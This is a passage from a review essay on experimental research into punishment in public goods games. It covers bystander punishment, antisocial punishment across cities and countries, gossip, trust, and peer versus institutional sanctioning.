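|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 65 | 61 |
| Paid to remove money | 11 | 21 |
| Removed at least 4 dollars | 2 | 13 |
| Average anger (0 to 5) | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Bystanders considered the behaviour as unfair as victims did, but their median response did not differ significantly from doing nothing. After adjustment for envy, they were also no angrier than bystanders who had seen a fair first round. Victims punished significantly more than bystanders, and about one in five victims took away at least the full 4 dollars.

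Pedersen and colleagues then described the same game to 538 people online and 394 students, and asked how they would feel and act. They conclude that earlier evidence of altruistic punishment could plausibly be explained by people mispredicting their own feelings. This also weakens the Zurich evidence for anger, because it came from people imagining a free rider.

The experiment shows that bystanders punish much less under these conditions, but it changed several features at once, so it can't show which one matters most. It also doesn't refute strong reciprocity, because the theory requires only a minority to punish, and 17 per cent of the bystanders did so at their own expense. A bigger problem for the theory is that so few punished hard enough to remove the offender's profit. Several bystanders acting together could have removed it, but the game didn't test this.

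*Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018) reports a similar result from later experiments by Pedersen and others. On average, people seldom punished selflessly on behalf of strangers outside a narrow set of laboratory conditions. Other researchers have found more punishment by bystanders. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants decided whether to punish a player who had returned none, a quarter or half of the money another player had entrusted to him. They punished less often and spent less on it when the victim was somebody else, but they still punished selfish players more than fair ones. They did so even when the target would never find out about the punishment, though they punished more when he would.

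Bystanders may also punish to protect themselves. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* proposes that, because humans evolved in small communities, people take the mistreatment of others as a sign that they may be next. On this view, a motive that evolved for self-defence can move a bystander to punish even in an anonymous game.

Strong reciprocity also assumes that people who punish free riders are themselves cooperators, but the evidence for this is poor. The review *Punishment* cites a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished just as much as cooperators. A game in which everyone can contribute and be punished may hide this pattern, because a selfish player who expects punishment will contribute too. Free riders can still deter other free riders by punishing them, since a fined player loses the same amount whoever imposes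 the fine. But evolutionary models that treat cooperation and punishment as one inherited trait lose support if the two don't occur together.

### Confrontation and gossip in daily life

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, followed 257 people over time and collected 1,507 reports of norm violations and how people responded. People were more likely to confront the offender when they were the victim, had more power or valued the offender more. They were more likely to gossip when the violation was severe or when they felt disgust, had less power or valued the offender less.

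In the public goods game, players spend more to punish larger offences. In daily life, people were more likely to gossip when an offence was more serious, and gossip takes little effort and hides the punisher. Guala recounts that Natalie Henrich found the same preference among Chaldeans in Detroit, who rebuked each other directly over minor matters such as recycling but dealt with serious ones behind the offender's back. The 2026 paper *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that gossip and avoidance carry less risk of retaliation than confrontation, which can also make the punisher disliked.

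A later field experiment comes closer to the test that Guala found missing. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, passengers saw a stranger commit either a small or a large violation. They reported stronger negative emotions towards the large violation and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. Yet across 404 observations, 14.9 per cent reprimanded the stranger for the large violation and 14.4 per cent for the small one. The reprimands weren't significantly harsher for the large violation either, though with only 59 of them the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The passengers' attitudes were much like those that researchers measure in the laboratory, but they didn't act on them, plausibly because they feared how a worse offender might react.

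People outside the laboratory are also less certain about what others have done. Yoella Bereby-Meyer, another of Guala's commentators, points out that players in the ultimatum game accept lower offers when they don't know how much money the proposer had to divide. They seem to give him the benefit of the doubt. Players in a public goods game can usually see exactly what everyone contributed, so they lack a common reason not to punish someone.

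Survey researchers have asked which of these everyday responses people approve of, and *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) extended the question well beyond the West. In *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, participants rated four responses: doing nothing, confrontation, ostracism and gossip. The offences included taking too much of a shared resource, singing in a library and wearing headphones at a funeral. Anger and disgust influenced the ratings, particularly in societies that give individuals more autonomy. Approval and disgust don't show what people do when they meet an offender, and the four options didn't include paying to reduce the offender's income.

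Reported responses to uncivil behavior vary as well. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Chinese participants considered uncivil people more immoral than British participants did and reported exerting more social control over them. Yet in experiments, the option to pay for punishment raised cooperation in Boston but not in Beijing, so a population can readily express disapproval without cooperating more when paid punishment is available.

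### If the usual sanction is cheap and reputational

Gossip and avoidance reduce the second-order free-rider problem, because people give up little by warning others about a cheat and may gain by avoiding him. Both also depend on conditions that anonymous games deliberately remove: people must know who did what, be able to tell others and be able to choose whom they deal with. A group that can't sustain cooperation through anonymous fines might therefore manage well if its members could recognise and avoid each other. Fines that sustain cooperation in an experiment might also have no equivalent in the group's daily life.

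The experiment in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* directly compared the two mechanisms among the Teop, a small-scale society in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea. It used participants' real standing among people they knew, instead of a reputation invented for the game, and found that concern for this standing promoted cooperation more than punishment did. A result from one society can't establish a general ranking, but most people deal with each other under conditions more like the Teop's than like those of experiments with anonymous students.

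If the Tsimane and the Hadza usually respond to offenders by avoiding them, their low rates of third-party punishment in experiments are weak evidence of how strictly they enforce norms. Similarly, students in Muscat may be no harder on generous people in daily life than students in Boston, since the experiment measured only one unfamiliar sanction. The sixteen cities still differed in how people used anonymous fines, and those differences would matter wherever an institution introduced such fines.

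Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties were paid to punish, the people they punished contributed less to others. They argue that this happens because the people punished can no longer tell whether the punisher objects to their behaviour or wants the money. Groups in the experiments didn't anticipate this effect and rewarded severe punishment, which lowered cooperation and their own welfare. In a similar arrangement, villages in the Italian Alps let guards of the common pastures keep a third of each fine between about 1200 and 1800. The guards worked under written rules that the villagers had adopted themselves, which may have made villagers less likely to doubt their motives.

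Gossip and other sanctions that take little effort can also be misused. A false rumour is as easy to spread as a true one, and its target can't correct it without hearing it. The deterrence calculation from the sixteen cities applies to gossip too. A free rider has a reason to change only if contributing improves his reputation enough to outweigh what he saves by keeping his tokens. If people gossip as harshly about generous members as about selfish ones, gossip will deter free riding no better than the fines did in Athens.

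## Why populations differ in punishment and its effects

The students in Boston and Athens played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain why punishment raised contributions in one city but not the other. Researchers have suggested that populations may respond differently because they differ in what people expect of strangers, how strongly they share a norm of contributing, how well the law works, or how readily people take revenge and compete for status. Countries that differ in one of these usually differ in the others too, so the explanations are hard to tell apart.

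### Separating attitudes from beliefs

Two people may each contribute 5 tokens for different reasons. One is willing to match what the others give but expects them to give little. The other expects them to give a lot and wants to profit from it. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases and analysed the choices of 360 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. They used groups of four, 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4.

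In the first game, nobody could punish. Each student chose a contribution, then filled in a table showing how much she would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The computer used the table of one randomly chosen student in each group, so both choices could cost real money. The table measures a student's attitude toward cooperation because her entries don't depend on what she expects the others to give. Students also guessed the others' average contribution and earned more for an accurate guess. The researchers looked up each student's guess in her own table to predict her contribution, then compared that prediction with what she actually gave.

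The students then joined new groups and played one round with punishment. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 2 from the person punished, instead of the usual 3. The students did not know the results of the first game, and there were no more rounds, so nobody could take revenge or gain from changing someone's later behaviour.

| Country | Expected from others, no punishment | Contributed, no punishment | Expected from others, punishment | Contributed, punishment |
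|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.88 | 7.10 | 8.89 | 8.06 |
| United Kingdom | 8.72 | 7.88 | 10.08 | 10.39 |
| Morocco | 6.22 | 4.63 | 6.95 | 5.36 |
| Turkey | 8.38 | 5.65 | 8.22 | 5.47 |

Conditional cooperation was the most common attitude in all four countries, and the share of students who held it didn't differ significantly between them. But for each extra token that the others gave, students in the United States and the United Kingdom were willing to add 0.44 tokens on average, compared with 0.29 for students in Morocco and Turkey.

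In Weber and colleagues' simulation, beliefs explain more of the gap in cooperation between the two pairs of countries than attitudes do, but together they leave around half of it unexplained. Without punishment, beliefs account for 37 per cent of the gap and attitudes for 14 per cent. With punishment, the figures are 38 and 5 per cent. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that beliefs drive most of the difference.

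Beliefs about what others will contribute also explain the lower contributions in Morocco better than those in Turkey. Without punishment, Moroccan students expected 2.7 tokens less from the others than American students did. If each expected token adds 0.44 tokens to a contribution, this would lower Moroccan contributions by about 1.2 tokens, roughly half of the 2.5-token gap between Moroccan and American students. Turkish students expected only half a token less than American students, yet they contributed almost 1.5 tokens less.

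Free riders received about as much punishment in Morocco and Turkey as in the United States and the United Kingdom. Antisocial punishment was close to zero in Morocco and Turkey and slightly higher in the other two countries. Yet contributions rose significantly only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Expectations may explain part of this. American and British students overestimated how much punishment there would be, which can make the threat more effective, while Moroccan students expected less punishment for free riding than the other three groups did. But Turkish students also expected free riders to be punished, and their contributions didn't rise significantly.

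Evidence from elsewhere mostly supports the emphasis on beliefs. Weber and colleagues cite an experiment in Italy by Maria Bigoni and others, in which northerners and southerners were about equally conditional in their cooperation, but northerners expected others to contribute more. Evidence from Russia is less consistent. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of research on antisocial punishment, describes a one-shot experiment in Switzerland and Russia in which Russians who expected high contributions still gave less than the Swiss. This suggests a difference in attitudes. But when Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni had people in four Russian groups fill in contribution tables, conditional cooperation was about as common as in Switzerland.

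### Does repetition explain the contrast with the sixteen cities?

In the sixteen-city experiment, students in Istanbul often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The Istanbul students whom Weber and colleagues tested later hardly ever did this. An obvious explanation is that the earlier students played ten rounds with the same people and had time to take revenge, while the later students played only one round.

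The Russian experiments show that revenge can't be the whole explanation. The city residents and villagers around Kursk played only one round with punishment, and they punished contributors heavily. In the one-shot comparison with Switzerland, Russians punished above-average contributors more than the Swiss did. Some students in the sixteen cities also punished contributors in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason for revenge.

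The price of punishment may also matter. Each punishment point removed 2 tokens in the experiment by Weber and colleagues, but 3 in those with the sixteen-city students and the people around Kursk. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment with Swiss participants in which antisocial punishment disappeared when punishing cost the punisher as much as the target. In the experiment by Egas and Riedl, antisocial punishment made up 28 per cent of all punishment when each token spent removed three, but only 13 per cent when it cost three tokens to remove one. The evidence is mixed, however, because an American experiment found no such effect of price on free riders who punished contributors.

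Repetition probably accounts for some of the contrast in Istanbul, but nobody can say how much, because the price of punishment also changed and the researchers recruited the two samples years apart. To find out, someone would have to run the one-round and ten-round games at the same price with students from the same university.

### Trust

Theory gives opposite predictions about whether punishment raises cooperation more where trust is high or where it is low. Punishment could have a larger effect where few people trust strangers, because it gives them a reason to expect others to contribute, whereas people in high-trust populations may contribute without any threat. But punishment could also work better where trust is high, because people who trust strangers may see a fine as a defence of a shared rule and feel guilty, while distrustful people may see it as an attack and retaliate.

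Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, tested these predictions with 83 comparisons of games with and without punishment, drawn from 33 papers and covering 7,361 participants in 18 countries. The effect size for each comparison was the difference in average contributions divided by the standard deviation. The average effect size was 0.77, which fell to 0.57 after they adjusted for null results that researchers had probably not published. They measured trust by the share of people in a national survey who said that most people can be trusted, estimated for people of about student age.

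Punishment raised contributions more in countries with higher trust. This relationship remained significant in all eight statistical models, which adjusted for various combinations of game features, national wealth, democracy, inequality, market competitiveness, religious attendance and civic norms. Trust alone explained 11 per cent of the variation in effect sizes. Adding the number of rounds, the size of the group and whether it stayed together raised this to 38 per cent, so these features explained more of the variation than trust did.

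The country averages show how loose the relationship is. The trust score is twice the estimated percentage of trusting people.

| Country | Trust score | Average effect of punishment | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 8.6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Russia | 56.6 | 0.03 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 59.0 | 0.70 | 15 |
| United States | 59.2 | 0.81 | 15 |
| Ukraine | 60.7 | 0.08 | 1 |
| South Korea | 74.5 | 1.64 | 1 |
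| Netherlands | 106.2 | 1.76 | 6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 106.9 | −0.15 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 123.0 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Denmark | 165.8 | 1.12 | 1 |

Russia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States have almost the same trust score, yet punishment had a large effect in two of them and hardly any in the other two. The contrast is even greater between Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands, whose trust scores are also about equal.

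Some of the contrast between countries also comes from the type of game played. Six of the seven Russian comparisons are from one-shot games, where punished players have no later round in which to change their behavior, so the Russian average of 0.03 mostly describes what happens in a single round. Punishment worked better in Switzerland in both types of game. In one-shot games, the effect was about 0.3 in Switzerland and between −0.17 and 0.18 in Russia. In the ten-round games of the sixteen-city experiment, it was 1.21 and 1.87 in the two Swiss cities and 0.39 in Samara, Russia.

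There is also less evidence about countries than the statistical models imply. Balliet and Van Lange had 69 effect sizes after combining overlapping results, but only 18 trust scores, because all experiments in a country share the same score. They don't report a correlation that counts each country once. I calculated it from their published averages, and it is about 0.41, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09). The same calculation for national wealth gives 0.52. This check is crude, because it gives Ukraine's single experiment as much weight as 15 American ones, but it gives no reason to prefer trust to wealth as the explanation.

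The meta-analysis includes data from the sixteen-city experiment, so it does not independently confirm that experiment's results. Twelve of the 18 countries contribute only one comparison each, and ten of those comparisons come from the sixteen-city experiment. Balliet and Van Lange had no other data for Greece, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Belarus and Ukraine, where punishment worked poorly or only moderately well.

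### Shared norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law. Civic norms could matter because a free rider who accepts that he should have contributed will probably understand why someone fined him, while one who doesn't share that norm may see only a stranger taking his money. The rule of law could have a less direct effect. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that punishing a cooperative person carries little risk where people often break norms and don't expect fair treatment from the authorities. Students might bring habits formed under those conditions into the laboratory.

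Balliet and Van Lange found only weak evidence that punishment works better where civic norms are stronger (p = 0.073). In their data, Greece has the weakest norms and punishment didn't work there, as the theory predicts. But Turkey has the strongest norms, at 9.39 out of 10, and punishment had a small effect there. People who tell an interviewer that dodging fares is never justified may still not accept a fine from an anonymous player, or they may be giving the answer that sounds respectable.

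Results from Romania fit the regional pattern. In an experiment that Sylwester and colleagues describe, American and Romanian students cooperated about equally when they couldn't punish. When they could, the Americans mostly punished free riders, while the Romanians often punished contributors too. The similar cooperation without punishment makes it less likely that the Romanian students were simply less cooperative from the start, but the experiment doesn't show whether courts, norms or something else caused the difference in punishment.

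The rule of law is especially hard to separate from trust. Weber and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.46 between the two across 57 countries. Good courts could make people more trusting, trusting people could build better courts, or wealth could improve both. Sylwester and colleagues note that the direction of causation is also unclear for antisocial punishment. The rule-of-law index and the punishment game both partly reflect how people in a country behave and what they think of one another. A society whose members often attack cooperative people may have trouble building fair institutions, which would also produce a correlation between antisocial punishment and weak rule of law.

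Northern and southern Italians live under the same national laws, so differences in their expectations must have some other source, such as how well local institutions apply those laws or how their neighbours have behaved in the past.

### Revenge

Some of the antisocial punishment in the sixteen cities was probably revenge. Students were not told who had punished them, but a free rider could reasonably suspect the contributors.

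Other experiments have let players identify and punish the people who punished them. In two of these, by Nikos Nikiforakis and by Laurent Denant-Boemont and colleagues, contributions fell. In the first stage of punishment in Nikiforakis's experiment, there was about as much antisocial punishment as usual, but players punished free riders much less, apparently because they feared retaliation. So revenge can undermine cooperation even in a group where few people punish contributors without provocation.

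None of this explains why students in Muscat would be more vengeful than students in Boston. In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, Otto (2026) proposes that beliefs about honour are part of the answer. In an honour culture, a person who has been wronged loses moral standing until he responds. Otto's mathematical model adds a second condition, that people care about the future, because revenge requires a sacrifice now and deters cheats later. He tested the model on 128 preindustrial societies and on survey data from 272 regions in 46 countries, and found support for both predictions.

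Otto's theory concerns revenge against people who cheat, which helps to enforce cooperation, whereas a free rider who retaliates against a contributor undermines it. The theory could still apply if students in honour cultures take an anonymous fine as an insult, deserved or not, but Otto didn't test that. His prediction about concern for the future also seems to conflict with an experiment in Spain, in which people who cared more about the present gave out more antisocial punishment. The prediction and the Spanish result can both be right if enforcing a rule takes patience but lashing out at a contributor doesn't.

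### Rivalry and scarcity

Sylwester and colleagues instead describe antisocial punishment as aggression driven by competition for status. They think it is most useful where resources are scarce and rank greatly affects how well people live. Someone who cares more about being ahead than about how many tokens she earns has a reason to punish anyone, including a contributor.

The arithmetic only partly supports this theory. A player who spends 1 token to remove 3 gains 2 tokens relative to her target but loses 1 relative to each of the other two members. The other three lose 1 token on average, the same as she does, so punishing doesn't change her position relative to the group as a whole and helps her only if she wants to overtake one particular person.

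Some experiments suggest that punishers want to come out ahead. In one game that Sylwester and colleagues review, a recipient could pay 1 dollar to take as much as she liked from the person who had divided the money. Two thirds of the punishments took more than was needed to make the two equal. In another game, players could send points that expressed disapproval but took no money. Players still sent these points to free riders, but antisocial punishment vanished, which suggests that people who punish contributors want to reduce their earnings rather than express disapproval. Rivalry can't explain every punisher, though, because a player who pays 3 tokens to remove 1 falls further behind her target, and some of Egas and Riedl's participants did this to people who had contributed more than they had.

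Anonymity is a bigger problem for the status theory. No participant in the sixteen cities could gain a reputation for toughness, because nobody learned who had punished whom. The theory therefore also requires that people carry competitive habits from daily life into a game where those habits bring them no benefit.

The evidence on scarcity is also weak. Antisocial punishment was more common in poorer countries, but China's income per person in 2011 was only about a quarter of Saudi Arabia's, and students in Chengdu punished contributors far less than students in Riyadh did. Weber and colleagues found almost no antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey, though both are much poorer than the United States. Spite also occurs in places where punishment strongly raises contributions, such as the Netherlands. In an experiment there, players destroyed a partner's money in 40 per cent of decisions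 when they had nothing to gain and no retaliation to fear.

### Different proportions of punishers

Antisocial punishment could be common in a city because everyone does a little of it or because a minority does a lot. *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment* (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2019) examines this by sorting the students from the sixteen cities into types by how they punished. It estimates the number of types from the data and finds two. About 65 per cent of students punished only free riders, while the other 35 per cent punished both free riders and contributors.

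Students who punished both free riders and cooperators made up 18 to 22 per cent of the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian samples, but 44 to 59 per cent of the ex-communist and Arabic-speaking samples. They punished free riders about as hard as the students who punished only free riders did, which explains why free riders received similar treatment almost everywhere even though the proportions differed. In the published version, Bruhin and colleagues (2020) set aside the 17.7 per cent of students who never punished and put the type that punishes both free riders and cooperators at 30.3 per cent.

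Moderate differences in these proportions can produce large differences between groups. If 20 per cent of students punish contributors, about 41 per cent of randomly formed groups of four contain none of them ($0.8^4$), compared with about 6 per cent if half of students do ($0.5^4$). Bruhin and colleagues found that groups made up entirely of students who punished both contributors and free riders earned 41 per cent less than groups made up entirely of students who punished only free riders.

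The types may not be stable personalities. Bruhin and colleagues classified students by their behavior over ten rounds with the same people, so someone who began by punishing only free riders and later took revenge on a contributor could be classified as the other type. In another experiment, though, researchers grouped antisocial punishers together without telling them, and the punishers kept punishing in the same way until the final rounds, which is some evidence of stability.

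### What so few countries can show

The 16 cities are in only 15 countries. With 15 independent cases, a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so many real but moderate effects would go undetected. Testing more students in Athens would improve the estimate for Athens but would not increase the number of countries.

The traits that might explain the results are also closely related. In Balliet and Van Lange's 18 countries, trust correlates at 0.50 with national wealth and 0.62 with market competitiveness, and wealth correlates at 0.70 with democracy. Wealth significantly predicted the effect of punishment, but its estimated effect fell to about zero when they added democracy to the model. This doesn't show that democracy matters rather than wealth, because a regression has to separate two closely related traits using the few countries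 that have one without the other, and a single unusual country can change the result.

Another difficulty is that neighbouring societies may not be independent cases, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine share a Soviet past, so their weak civic norms and antisocial punishment may reflect one history rather than three separate cases of weak norms leading to antisocial punishment. Bruhin and colleagues group the sixteen cities into six cultural areas. If only those six areas were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The true number of independent cases is probably between six and fifteen. Adding Romania to the sample would raise that number less than adding a country with a very different history.

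Finally, the surveys cover whole nations, but the players in each country were students at one university. Weber and colleagues say that representative samples would take about 1,000 people per country, too many for a laboratory experiment like theirs. In their Turkish sample, national trust was a poor guide to what the students expected of one another. The trust score implies that only about 4 per cent of young people in Turkey think most people can be trusted, compared with about 30 per cent in the United States. Yet without punishment, the Istanbul students expected others to give 8.4 tokens, close to the 8.9 that the American students expected.

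An experiment within one city could avoid most of these problems, because the students would share the same courts, wealth and history. Researchers could truthfully tell some groups about earlier groups that had contributed a lot, tell others about groups that had contributed little, and then let everyone punish. If punishment raised contributions more in the groups told about high contributions, beliefs would be a cause of its success and not just correlated with it across countries.

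## Punishment by leaders and institutions instead of peers

Peers can punish people who contribute, as well as people who have just fined a free rider. Real communities often appoint someone to do the punishing, as the Alpine villages did when they hired guards for their pastures. Researchers have tested whether groups do better when punishment comes from a leader, an elected monitor or a fixed rule, and whether it matters how the leader or rule was put in place.

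### Counter-punishment

In the standard game, players can't retaliate against those who punish them. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which they could.

Revenge can be very expensive. In the example with one free rider and three contributors, a contributor who fines the free rider is left with 20 tokens, and he is left with 32. If he then spends 4 tokens on revenge, she drops to 8 and he drops to 28. Together the two fines cut the group's total from 116 to 84, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. A contributor who foresees this has a good reason not to fine him.

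Cooperators in the experiment punished less, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish. In the working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), cooperation declined over time in both fixed groups and groups whose members kept changing. Retaliation did less damage in the 30-round Melbourne experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis, where it reduced earnings but not contributions.

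### How a central sanction works

Institutional punishment means punishment by a leader, an elected monitor or a fixed rule that the group funds or accepts. One common version works like this:

1. Each member pays a fee into a fund before anyone contributes to the pool.
2. Members decide how much to contribute.
3. An observer records who contributed and who paid the fee.
4. A person or a rule decides whom to fine and how much.
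5. The fund pays for the fines, and members have no way to refuse them.

In a 1986 experiment by the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, players could pay into a fund for penalising low contributors. In other versions, the experimenter pays for enforcement, or a leader pays for each fine herself.

Suppose each of the four players in the standard game pays a fee of 1 token into the fund, and each token in the fund can remove 3 from a target. The fund can then take 12 tokens from one player, which is exactly what he gains by keeping all 20 of his own. This can deter a single free rider in a group of contributors, but it can't get cooperation started among four free riders, because fining all of them equally would take only 3 tokens from each.

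Paying in advance also makes the second-order free-rider problem easier to solve. Under peer punishment, a contributor who would never punish anyone looks the same as a willing punisher as long as nobody free rides. With a fund, members pay before any offence, so a member who refuses to pay is visible in every round. Refusing saves her 1 token, so any fine above 1 token leaves her worse off than if she had paid. The same fund can impose this fine, so the group doesn't need another level of punishers to watch the first.

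The disadvantage is that players must pay the fee even when everyone cooperates. If the group spends it on keeping an enforcer ready, four full contributors end the round with 31 tokens each, whereas they would keep all 32 if a believable threat of punishment by peers were enough to make them cooperate. The loss of one token is small compared with the 12 tokens per player that full cooperation adds in the standard game, but it could outweigh the benefit in a game where cooperation adds little.

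A central punisher also needs to know what people did. If one observation in five is wrong, a free rider pays the fine 80 per cent of the time and a contributor pays it 20 per cent of the time. The expected difference is only 60 per cent of the fine, so a fine of 12 tokens has to rise to 20 to deter free riding. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared peer and central punishment with information of varying quality. Overall, behaviour was similar under both systems when information was perfect or too noisy to be of much use. At intermediate levels of noise, peer punishment escalated. It sustained cooperation for longer than central punishment but greatly reduced efficiency. Giving one player all the power to punish removed most of the punishment of cooperators, but it did not raise contributions.

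In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) let players choose between institutions. Their theory predicted that players would choose a central punisher unless contributions were very hard to observe. In the experiment, observability affected players' choices only in combination with whether the institution avoided punishing contributors.

Groups can create a central punisher themselves. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players transfer their power to punish to other members of the group. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer this power sustained cooperation, because cooperators who didn't punish gave theirs to members who would use it for the group. In an experiment by Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment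 of defectors*, players left punishment to the strongest member of the group without any transfer of power, even when that member lost money by punishing.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether free riders avoid groups that can fine them. Their experiment had 84 participants in seven groups of 12. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without. The experimenter multiplied each community's pool by 1.6 and shared it among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning community could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. These were still peer sanctions because nobody appointed an enforcer, and the "institution"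 was the rule that allowed members to impose them.

A player earned 40 tokens per round if nobody in her community contributed and 52 if everyone contributed fully. In the first round, 37 per cent of players chose the sanctioning community, where they earned 39.2 tokens on average, against 44.3 in the other community. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen the sanctioning community, and they earned 51.4 on average. The three economists called the sanctioning institution the "undisputed winner" in an abstract that Giberson (2006) quotes.

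Part of the reason may be that players saw the earnings in both communities after each round. As contributors left the community without sanctions, free riders had fewer people there to exploit, and they could do better by moving and contributing. Only about a fifth of the high contributors in the sanctioning community punished others.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly in seven European laboratories, with 144 participants in each (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table shows average earnings and contributions in the sanctioning community in the last round. The final column is a rough estimate, based on those averages, of the tokens that punishment destroyed per player.

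| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Contribution | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 0.2 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 1.8 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 1.1 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 5.0 |
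| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 1.6 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 6.0 |

The main results held in five of the seven laboratories. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning community contributed far more than the others but did not earn significantly more, apparently because they were still punishing heavily in the last round. The original players were reluctant to join the sanctioning community at first, but players in the seven laboratories were not, and in Zurich and Valencia a significant majority chose it from the start.

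The comparison of earnings somewhat overstates the sanctioning community's advantage. By the last round in Zurich, only 5 of the 144 players were left in the community without sanctions, and the contributors had abandoned it, so its earnings were easy to beat. In Oxford, the sanctioning community earned 42.6 tokens in the last round, slightly less than the 43.6 that the community without sanctions had earned in the first. Still, contributions without punishment usually decline, so those first-round earnings would probably not have lasted.

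Lo Iacono and colleagues cancelled further sessions planned in New York, Santiago de Chile and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic, and they warn against generalising to places with other cultural traditions. *Culture and prevalence of sanctioning institutions* (Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi, 2021) offers one test across cultures, with participants in Germany and Turkey. Initial choices and contributions differed somewhat between the two countries, but the sanctioning institution clearly prevailed in both, and behaviour developed similarly.

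This contrasts sharply with the sixteen-city experiment, where punishment raised contributions in Istanbul by only 1.7 tokens. Gürdal and colleagues attribute the difference to free choice, since students in the earlier experiment had to play with punishment. When people can choose, those who want to cooperate can join the sanctioning community first, and contributing is already normal there by the time the others arrive. That explanation is plausible, but free choice may account for only part of the contrast, because the 2006 design also had larger groups than the sixteen-city game, ran for 30 rounds and included an option to reward.

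Groups can also choose an institution by vote, which binds the members who voted against it. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, let groups decide whether members should be able to reward or punish each other. Having the choice raised cooperation considerably. Groups typically voted for rewards, although punishment was even more effective at keeping contributions high. A group may therefore not choose the institution that produces the most cooperation, although its members could reasonably prefer a system that doesn't destroy their money.

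### Monitors and leaders in Africa

The players in these experiments met in a laboratory and had no history with each other. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) worked with existing communities and gave the power to punish to a single monitor. According to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011), 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a variant of the public goods game. Some groups elected their monitor, and others were assigned one at random.

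Baldassarri and Grossman found that central sanctioning raised cooperation among farmers, who responded more to an elected monitor than to a randomly chosen one. They attribute the difference to legitimacy, meaning that people accept the monitor's right to punish because of how she was chosen. But an election may also select someone the farmers already respect or expect to punish fairly, so the difference may partly reflect who the monitor is. The comparison with randomly chosen monitors does rule out the simpler explanation that any central monitor has the same effect.

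How a group appoints its punisher may help explain why central punishment has a mixed record. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, an experimental study of collective sanctions, a meta-analysis found peer punishment more effective than central punishment, but an authority elected by the group can do better than peers.

Central punishment also concentrates the damage a bad punisher can do. In the sixteen cities, about 35 per cent of students punished contributors as well as free riders. Under peer punishment, a contributor facing one such student has two other group members who may not punish her. If each group gave one randomly chosen member all the power to punish, about a third of groups would get such a leader, and no other member could make up for it.

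Michael Kosfeld and Devesh Rustagi (2015) ran a social dilemma experiment in Ethiopia in which the leaders of forest groups could punish members of their group as third parties. The leaders all faced the same situation but punished in very different ways. Groups whose leaders emphasised equality and efficiency managed their forests better, while groups whose leaders punished indiscriminately did worse. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a badly run group may also be more likely to end up with a leader who punishes indiscriminately. But the study links how leaders punish in an experiment to the state of a real shared resource, which most research on peer punishment does not do.

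Leaders may also punish for profit. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they gained from the punishment itself. Alam and Rai similarly found that people contribute less when they suspect a punisher of wanting the money.

### An imposed rule in China

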